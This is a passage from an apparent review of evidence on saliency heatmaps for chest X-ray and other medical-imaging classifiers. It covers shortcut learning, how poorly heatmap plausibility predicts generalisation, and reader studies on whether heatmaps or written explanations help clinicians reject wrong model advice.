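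Two tasks used real X-rays. In the first, networks had to detect an enlarged heart on images from the Spanish PadChest collection and from NIH. During training, 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart came from PadChest, and in the test 90% came from NIH. The mask was a circle that left out the edges of the image. In the second task, networks had to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was the direction of the X-ray beam, whose link with pneumonia was also reversed between training and test. The mask was a set of boxes around the pneumonia.

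The table shows the average over ten training runs. Overlap compares the brightest part of a plain gradient heatmap with the mask.

| Training | Enlarged heart: AUROC | Enlarged heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
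| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Without the planted shortcuts, ordinary training reached an AUROC of 0.93 for an enlarged heart and 0.76 for pneumonia, so the shortcuts greatly reduced performance. An AUROC of 0.20 is far worse than guessing, because the network had learned to associate pneumonia with one beam direction and the test reversed that association.

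For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the overlap fell slightly. GradMask produced the best overlap, but its AUROC of 0.49 is no better than guessing, so choosing between these two models by their heatmaps would have meant picking the worse one. Overlap and AUROC agreed better for an enlarged heart, where ActDiff and GradMask improved both. But masked training generalised best on average, and its heatmaps highlighted the shoulders even more than those of the ordinary network.

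Across the six rows, the rank correlation between AUROC and overlap is about 0.4 for an enlarged heart and −0.5 for pneumonia. With only six methods, both figures are consistent with no relation. Viviano and colleagues plotted every training run and also found no positive relation on the real X-rays.

GradMask also improved the heatmaps for enlarged hearts when there was no planted shortcut to correct. It raised the overlap from 0.48 to 0.55, while the AUROC went from 0.93 to 0.94.

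This is why they call saliency a possible red herring. When a heatmap highlights the shoulder, that region looks like the cause of the model's failure, and a developer may spend months moving the highlight to the lungs without making the model work any better elsewhere. They suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be in a particular part of the image, which fits the contrast example.

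Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small and the shifts unusually large, and that shortcuts inside the mask could have survived. The circular mask is also a lenient standard of plausibility, because a heatmap could overlap with it well and still miss the heart. Finally, a plausible heatmap may be somewhat better evidence when the network was not trained to produce one. That objection applies to GradMask and RRR more than to ActDiff, which never uses a heatmap.

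### Cropping the image to the lungs

A simpler way to get plausible heatmaps is to remove everything except the lungs from the images. Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*. They collected 2,678 X-rays from eight sources and trained three types of network to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs. They trained each type once on full images and once on images in which another network had blanked out everything outside the lungs.

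To avoid picking convenient examples, the researchers averaged the LIME and Grad-CAM heatmaps of all test images into one map per network and class. With full images, the maps often concentrated on the upper corners, where hospitals print text. With cropped images, every map showed the shape of the lungs.

But with cropped images, the best F1 score fell from 0.94 to 0.83 for COVID-19 and from 0.91 to 0.89 for other pneumonia. Teixeira and colleagues still consider the cropped models more realistic and the full-image models unfit for use, because the full-image models relied on information outside the lungs.

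They may be right, but the heatmaps are weak evidence for it. When an image contains nothing but lungs, there is almost nothing else for a heatmap to highlight, so it is almost certain to look plausible whatever the model has learned. Cropping had not removed the shortcuts either. Networks could still identify which collection a cropped X-ray came from, with an F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.93 for full images. For the collection that supplied most of the normal X-rays, the score was 0.91 even after cropping.

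The lower F1 score has at least two possible explanations. Cropping may have removed a shortcut that inflated the result, in which case the cropped model should hold up better at a new hospital. Or it may have removed useful evidence, such as diseased areas that the cropping network mistook for background, in which case the cropped model would be worse there too.

Teixeira and colleagues tested whether models could recognise COVID-19 images from sources they had not learned from, and reached F1 scores of 0.77 and 0.70. But they ran this test only with cropped images. To find out which model generalises better, they would have had to run the full-image model on the same X-rays. A fall in its F1 score from 0.94 to 0.65 would have justified cropping, while a fall to only 0.85 would have made the full-image model the better choice despite its strange heatmaps, at least for those hospitals.

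### Heatmaps and accuracy at new hospitals

Data from 2026 allow a similar comparison without planted shortcuts or special training. Chapagai and colleagues measured how often the Grad-CAM peak fell inside the radiologists' outline or box at each of their three sites. The table shows this rate alongside the average classification AUROC for the findings that NIH shares with each new site.

| Model and new site | Heatmap peak on the abnormality, NIH → new site | Classification AUROC, NIH → new site |
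|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 48.7% → 54.1% | 0.857 → 0.824 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 48.7% → 32.7% | 0.829 → 0.893 |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 18.8% → 36.8% | 0.844 → 0.803 |
| ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 18.8% → 22.4% | 0.817 → 0.886 |

In three of the four rows, heatmap quality and classification performance moved in opposite directions, so anyone using the heatmaps to predict where each model would rank X-rays well would mostly have been wrong. This doesn't mean that worse heatmaps are a good sign, because the outlined findings differ between the sites, only 191 NIH findings had a box, and cleaner labels probably explain part of the rise in Hanoi.

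A model can also fail at a new hospital even when its heatmaps remain similar. With all findings pooled, DenseNet-121's heatmaps were about as concentrated on the chest at Stanford as at NIH. Yet the model missed almost every case of oedema at Stanford because its threshold, which a heatmap does not show, no longer suited the X-rays. Chapagai and colleagues cite two related studies. One summarised how much of the heatmaps fell inside the lungs across groups of patients, and the other tracked localisation from the NIH images to those from Hanoi.

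### Finding a fault and ruling one out

Heatmaps can help developers find a fault in a model, but they are nearly useless for showing that it has none. If the heatmaps repeatedly mark a hospital's text tag, the developer can cover the tag, run the model again and see whether the score changes. This test is necessary because a heatmap can highlight a tag that the model ignores, as the false alarms in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment show. If the score changes, the fault is real, even if the model's accuracy looks good.

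Plausible heatmaps don't show that a model doesn't rely on a shortcut. A shortcut may be missing from the inspected images, lie over the lungs, or affect the whole image.

To show that a model generalises, researchers have to test it on patients at other hospitals, with the model and its thresholds fixed in advance. To compare two models, they should run both on the same X-rays and report the difference with its uncertainty. Testing at several hospitals is better than testing at one, and in at least some of them the suspected shortcut should not be associated with the disease. For pneumothorax, where the suspected shortcut is a chest drain, researchers should report results separately for patients who don't yet have one. A high overall score at a hospital where most pneumothorax patients have a drain wouldn't show whether the model detects the disease or the drain.

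Even this covers only the shortcuts people have thought of and the hospitals they have tested. Heatmaps can point to other possible shortcuts, as they did for the COVID-19 detectors. If they point to none, the developer doesn't know which feature to change and so has no experiment to run.

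## Do heatmaps help clinicians notice the model's mistakes?

A radiologist can compare the marked spot with the image itself, which the enrichment score does not do. Suppose a model wrongly flags a pneumothorax and the heatmap marks the edge of the lung. The enrichment is high, so a program using that score would miss the error. The radiologist can see that the lung at that edge reaches the ribs, and reject the flag. A heatmap that fails as an automatic error detector could therefore still help a trained reader by showing where to look.

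Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023) argue in *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* that radiologists can check a finding more quickly and easily when the software shows where it is. They expect a radiologist to confidently reject a prediction of pneumothorax if the heatmap marks only a chest drain as evidence.

But a heatmap could also make a wrong flag more believable. X-rays contain many ambiguous shadows, and a red patch on one of them may convince a reader who would otherwise have doubted the model. Accepting wrong advice is called overreliance, and automation bias is the general tendency to trust a machine's output too much. To find out whether heatmaps reduce or increase overreliance, researchers have to test them on readers.

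### Why the advice must sometimes be wrong

Overall accuracy can hide overreliance. Imagine a model whose advice is correct for 80% of patients, and a heatmap that simply makes readers more willing to agree with it:

| Readers' accuracy | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| When the advice is correct | 90% | 95% |
| When the advice is wrong | 40% | 30% |
| Overall | 80% | 82% |

The readers' overall accuracy improves, but they catch fewer of the model's mistakes.

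An experiment that uses only correct advice measures just the first row. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports such an experiment, in which visual explanations improved the diagnoses of physicians who were not radiologists. This is evidence that explanations can stop people from ignoring good advice. But when all the advice is correct, anything that makes readers agree with it more often will look helpful. To test whether heatmaps help readers notice mistakes, researchers have to give readers the same wrong advice with and without a heatmap.

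### Heatmaps that plainly mark the wrong place

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately built a model that made mistakes. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians saw each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause of the patient's acute respiratory failure.

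The clinicians saw two patients without a model's advice, and 73.0% of their diagnoses were correct. They then saw three patients with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. At random, 226 clinicians got heatmaps with all the predictions and 231 got none. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the accuracy in each group:

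| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of 2.3 points (calculated before rounding) has a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have helped a little, or not at all. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps did not mitigate the harm, but the interval does not rule out a moderate benefit. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about four points less accurate than with no model.

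University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to recognise age, and its heatmaps marked signs of age such as low bone density, clearly outside the lungs. Durak and colleagues would call such a heatmap a red flag. The mistake should have been easy to notice, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

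One likely reason is that the clinicians did not know how to interpret the heatmaps. AuntMinnie reports that 66.7% of the participants were unaware that a model could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. A clinician who doesn't know that a model can infer age from bones may think a highlighted collarbone is an error in the heatmap. Jabbour told the university that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Radiologists who know about shortcuts might do better, but the experiment did not test them.

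The comparison is also between two kinds of model rather than between correct and wrong predictions. A model that flags pneumonia in everyone over 80 is still right about those who have it, and a standard model makes mistakes too.

### Marks that look convincing

Most wrong flags have less obvious heatmaps than these. A 2022 experiment tested how readers respond to wrong advice when its explanation looks competent. Researchers gave 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and most still in training, eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated assistant. The advice was correct for six X-rays and wrong for two. One group saw boxes around the areas that had supposedly led to the advice (a local explanation). The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis beside the patient's own (a global explanation).

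| Physicians' accuracy | Local explanation (boxes) | Global explanation (typical X-ray) |
|---|---|---|
| Advice correct | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |

When the advice was correct, physicians did clearly better with boxes than with typical X-rays. When the advice was wrong, about three quarters of the diagnoses were wrong in both groups (23.6% were correct with boxes and 26.1% with typical X-rays), although the physicians had opened each X-ray before they saw the advice. That difference could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation that treats every reading as independent gives a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so boxes could have been noticeably worse or slightly better than typical X-rays.

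Whether the advice was correct mattered far more than the type of explanation. For one X-ray showing a pneumothorax on the right side, 67 of 69 physicians made the diagnosis when they received correct advice with boxes. Only 7 of 26 did when they were wrongly advised, also with boxes, that it showed pneumonia at the base of the right lung.

Boxes also made physicians quicker to accept the advice. They spent about 19 seconds on it with boxes and about 23 with a typical X-ray, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers' measure of uncritical trust, which combined speed and degree of agreement, was higher for boxes even when the advice was wrong. This is consistent with the idea that a mark on the image makes advice more persuasive without making it easier to judge.

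Three radiologists drew these boxes to look like the output of a good system, so they were neater than the patches Grad-CAM computes and probably seldom fell in absurd places. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about whether a misplaced heatmap helps physicians notice an error. It also had no group that saw the advice without an explanation, so we can't tell whether physicians would have caught more mistakes that way.

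### When the heatmap and the advice disagree

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) did include such a group, and used real Grad-CAM heatmaps from a DenseNet. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays: 20 with the model's advice alone, 20 with a heatmap added, 20 with a written explanation added and 20 with both. The advice named one finding, such as pneumonia, and was correct 70% of the time. Participants rated the finding as absent, possibly present or definitely present.

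Three expert radiologists had also rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained, on a scale from 1 to 7. This is a separate question from whether the advice is correct, as in the earlier example of the collapsed lung. Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations at the median rating, which gives four kinds of case:

| | Explanation in the lower half | Explanation in the upper half |
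|---|---|---|
| **Advice correct** | Confusing | Convincing |
| **Advice wrong** | Revealing | Misleading |

In one case, the model wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lung, but its explanations had high ratings, and participants who saw them tended to agree with the model. In another, it wrongly suggested atelectasis, and its poor explanations helped participants spot the error.

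When heatmaps disagreed with the advice, as in the confusing and misleading cases, they lowered accuracy by 4.9 percentage points compared with advice alone. When heatmaps and advice agreed, showing a heatmap and text together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over advice alone and by 4.5 points over a heatmap alone. Subtracting these gains suggests that a heatmap alone raised accuracy by only about 1.8 points in these cases.

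If these estimates are right, a heatmap has to agree with the advice in about 73% of cases before its benefits outweigh its harm, because 0.73 × 1.8 roughly equals 0.27 × 4.9. The estimates are too uncertain to make 73% a standard, but they show why a few good examples cannot justify a heatmap. A reader with a new X-ray does not know which of the four cases applies.

The experiment also doesn't show how common each case is. Wrong advice generally came with worse explanations, which is encouraging, but the same radiologists judged both, so their own diagnoses may have influenced the ratings. Kayser and colleagues also chose the X-rays so that low, middle and high ratings were all well represented, and hospitals don't select X-rays this way.

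Across all X-rays, none of the four conditions was significantly better than any other. Across all cases of wrong advice, participants were 6.2 points more accurate with heatmaps than with written explanations, but Kayser and colleagues report no significant gain from heatmaps over the advice alone. Some of their effects were no longer significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons, though the benefit of combining heatmaps with text in the favourable cases remained significant.

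### How often readers change their minds

Another way to isolate the effect of a heatmap is to ask for a diagnosis before and after showing it. Wollek and colleagues did this with three radiologists, two of them still in training, and 160 X-rays, 110 of which showed a pneumothorax. The radiologists first saw each X-ray with the model's prediction, then with a heatmap. Their sensitivity rose from 64% to 65%, and their specificity stayed at 84%.

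Wollek and colleagues also give the results without the model's incorrect predictions. Subtracting these from the totals shows what happened when the model was wrong:

| Model's prediction | Readings | Correct before the heatmap | Correct after the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flag | 210 | 162 (77%) | 165 (79%) |
| Wrong flag | 90 | 70 (78%) | 70 (78%) |
| Missed pneumothorax | 120 | 49 (41%) | 51 (43%) |
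| Correct negative | 60 | 56 (93%) | 56 (93%) |

The radiologists accepted 20 of the 90 wrong flags before they saw the heatmaps and 20 afterwards, though not necessarily the same 20. Among the missed findings, the heatmaps brought a net gain of only two readings. With three readers and just 20 acceptances to correct, a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected, but there is no sign of a large one. Also, 20 of the 160 heatmaps did not come from the model. Some were random, and others were based on the true outline of the pneumothorax.

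The radiologists found far fewer of the pneumothoraces the model had missed than of those it had flagged. Wollek and colleagues suspect that the model's wrong predictions biased the radiologists. Pneumothoraces that a model misses may also be harder for people to see, which probably explains some of the gap.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (2025) describes a newer experiment in which 94 radiographers, 54 of them students, looked for abnormalities on bone X-rays. They answered once without help, again after seeing the model's heatmap, and a third time after also seeing its diagnosis and confidence. The model was wrong on more than a third of the examinations.

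| Participants' accuracy | No help | After the heatmap | After the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model correct | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Model wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

When the model was right, clinicians' accuracy improved only after they saw its diagnosis. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 4.8 points, mostly after they saw the heatmap, though the drop may be due to chance. The heatmap's only statistically significant effect was to lower accuracy on examinations that showed an abnormality, by 4.2 or 8.2 points depending on how the researchers averaged the results. A heatmap without a diagnosis may be hard to interpret because the reader cannot tell whether the colour marks a suspected fracture or normal bone.

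This is an unusual way to present a heatmap, and the viewing conditions were poor. Forty of the 94 participants used a mobile phone, and only three used a diagnostic workstation. Someone who struggles to see a fracture on a small screen may rely on the coloured patch more than someone with a better display.

Heatmaps have not shown a clear benefit under better conditions either. The 2026 systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heatmap. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons went through the three stages in the same order, so some of the overall gain could also come from looking at each scan for longer.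 The review's summary does not separate cases where the model was right from cases where it was wrong, but with such a small gain, heatmaps are unlikely to have greatly improved error detection unless they also made the neurosurgeons less accurate when the model was right.

### Feeling helped and being helped

Readers may like heatmaps that do not improve their decisions. The three radiologists in Wollek and colleagues' study rated Grad-CAM heatmaps as useful in 30% of readings where the model was wrong, and heatmaps based on the vision transformer's attention as useful in 45%. A radiologist could have found a heatmap useful because it exposed the mistake or because it seemed to confirm the wrong prediction, and the ratings do not distinguish between the two. Since the radiologists rejected no more wrong flags on balance, these ratings are not evidence that heatmaps helped to catch them.

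Kayser and colleagues asked how useful the explanation was for deciding whether the model was right. When participants correctly disagreed with the model, they found heatmaps more useful if the experts had rated those heatmaps as less correct. This supports the idea that a bad heatmap sometimes helps people notice a bad prediction. Yet participants ranked heatmaps last of the four options, slightly below no explanation. They also thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same classifier. Such scepticism is useful only if it is greater when the model is wrong.

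Users may also prefer heatmaps that score worse on other measures of quality. The two radiologists in the Hyderabad audit, for example, preferred heatmaps that overlapped less with the abnormality. Much of the research still relies on users' opinions. The 2026 review rated only eight studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated Grad-CAM highly for trust and understandability, but it did not test whether their trust was deserved.

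How often readers change their minds is not a good measure either, because a change helps the patient only if the first answer was wrong and the second is right. In the 2025 experiment with radiographers, students changed their answer after a heatmap 23.5% of the time and qualified radiographers 14.3%. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, examined trust and changes of mind among more specialised radiographers.

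### Do written explanations work better?

A written explanation can give reasons that a heatmap cannot, for example that a shadow has the shape of a collapsed lung, which may also make it more persuasive. Participants in Kayser and colleagues' experiment agreed with the model 67.3% of the time when its advice came with text, compared with 63.8% on average in the other conditions. When the advice was wrong but the text contained mostly correct information, they were 10.1 percentage points more likely to agree than when they had no explanation. They still preferred text to every other option.

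*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result, but its data contain little evidence that text explanations help radiologists notice the model's mistakes. In the study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from CT or MRI images and a short description. Some worked without help, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or step-by-step reasoning.

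Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who got little or no explanation. But the step-by-step advice was also correct more often, for 80% of patients versus 75%. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at patients for whom all formats were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this excludes the cases where the advice made the largest difference, so this result does not prove that the reasoning was useless.

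The most direct evidence is how often radiologists followed wrong advice. When the explanation was also wrong, they followed the advice in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with little or no explanation. With the list of five diagnoses, they adopted a wrong first suggestion in 80.0% of such cases. The format clearly matters, but radiologists were no better at rejecting the model's mistakes when they read its reasoning than when they saw little or no explanation.

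### From an experiment to a reading room

None of these experiments fully reproduces clinical work, and the differences could bias the results in either direction. Participants had no patients at stake, but they knew researchers were testing their judgement, and Kayser and colleagues doubled the pay of the best 20%. A radiologist with a long list of X-rays to read may check each heatmap less carefully. In an editorial cited by AuntMinnie, Rohan Khera of Yale University and colleagues warn that time pressure is likely to worsen automation bias.

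On the other hand, a radiologist who uses the same product for months can learn its typical mistakes. Participants in Wollek and colleagues' study said afterwards that the heatmaps had helped them understand the model's weaknesses, such as its reliance on chest drains. A radiologist who has seen ten wrong pneumothorax flags with the drain highlighted may well reject the next one. Short experiments cannot measure this kind of learning, especially if participants see only two or three wrong predictions.

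The share of wrong advice also matters, because people tend to stop checking a system that is nearly always right. The advice was wrong 25% of the time in the experiment with boxes and 30% of the time in Kayser and colleagues' study. About half or more of the flags from Chapagai and colleagues' models were wrong, so a reader who looks only at flags might see mistakes more often than the participants in those two studies did, at least with models of that quality.

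These results fit Ghassemi and colleagues' objection that explanations cannot give assurance about individual patients better than they fit the hope that readers will catch what the software misses. But the experiments do not show that heatmaps are useless to experts. Jabbour and colleagues did not test a group of radiologists, Kayser and colleagues deliberately recruited non-specialists, and Wollek and colleagues had only three readers.

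Studies also haven't compared heatmaps directly with the model's confidence. In the experiment with boxes, the researchers showed every physician a confidence figure chosen at random between 65% and 94%, so it was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. A better experiment would give radiologists the model's real flags and confidence, add a heatmap for a random half of the readings, and count how many correct and wrong flags they reject in each half.

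Such an experiment would need almost 400 readings of wrong flags with heatmaps, and as many without, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share that radiologists reject. It would need more if each radiologist read many X-rays. Wollek and colleagues had 90 readings of wrong flags in total.
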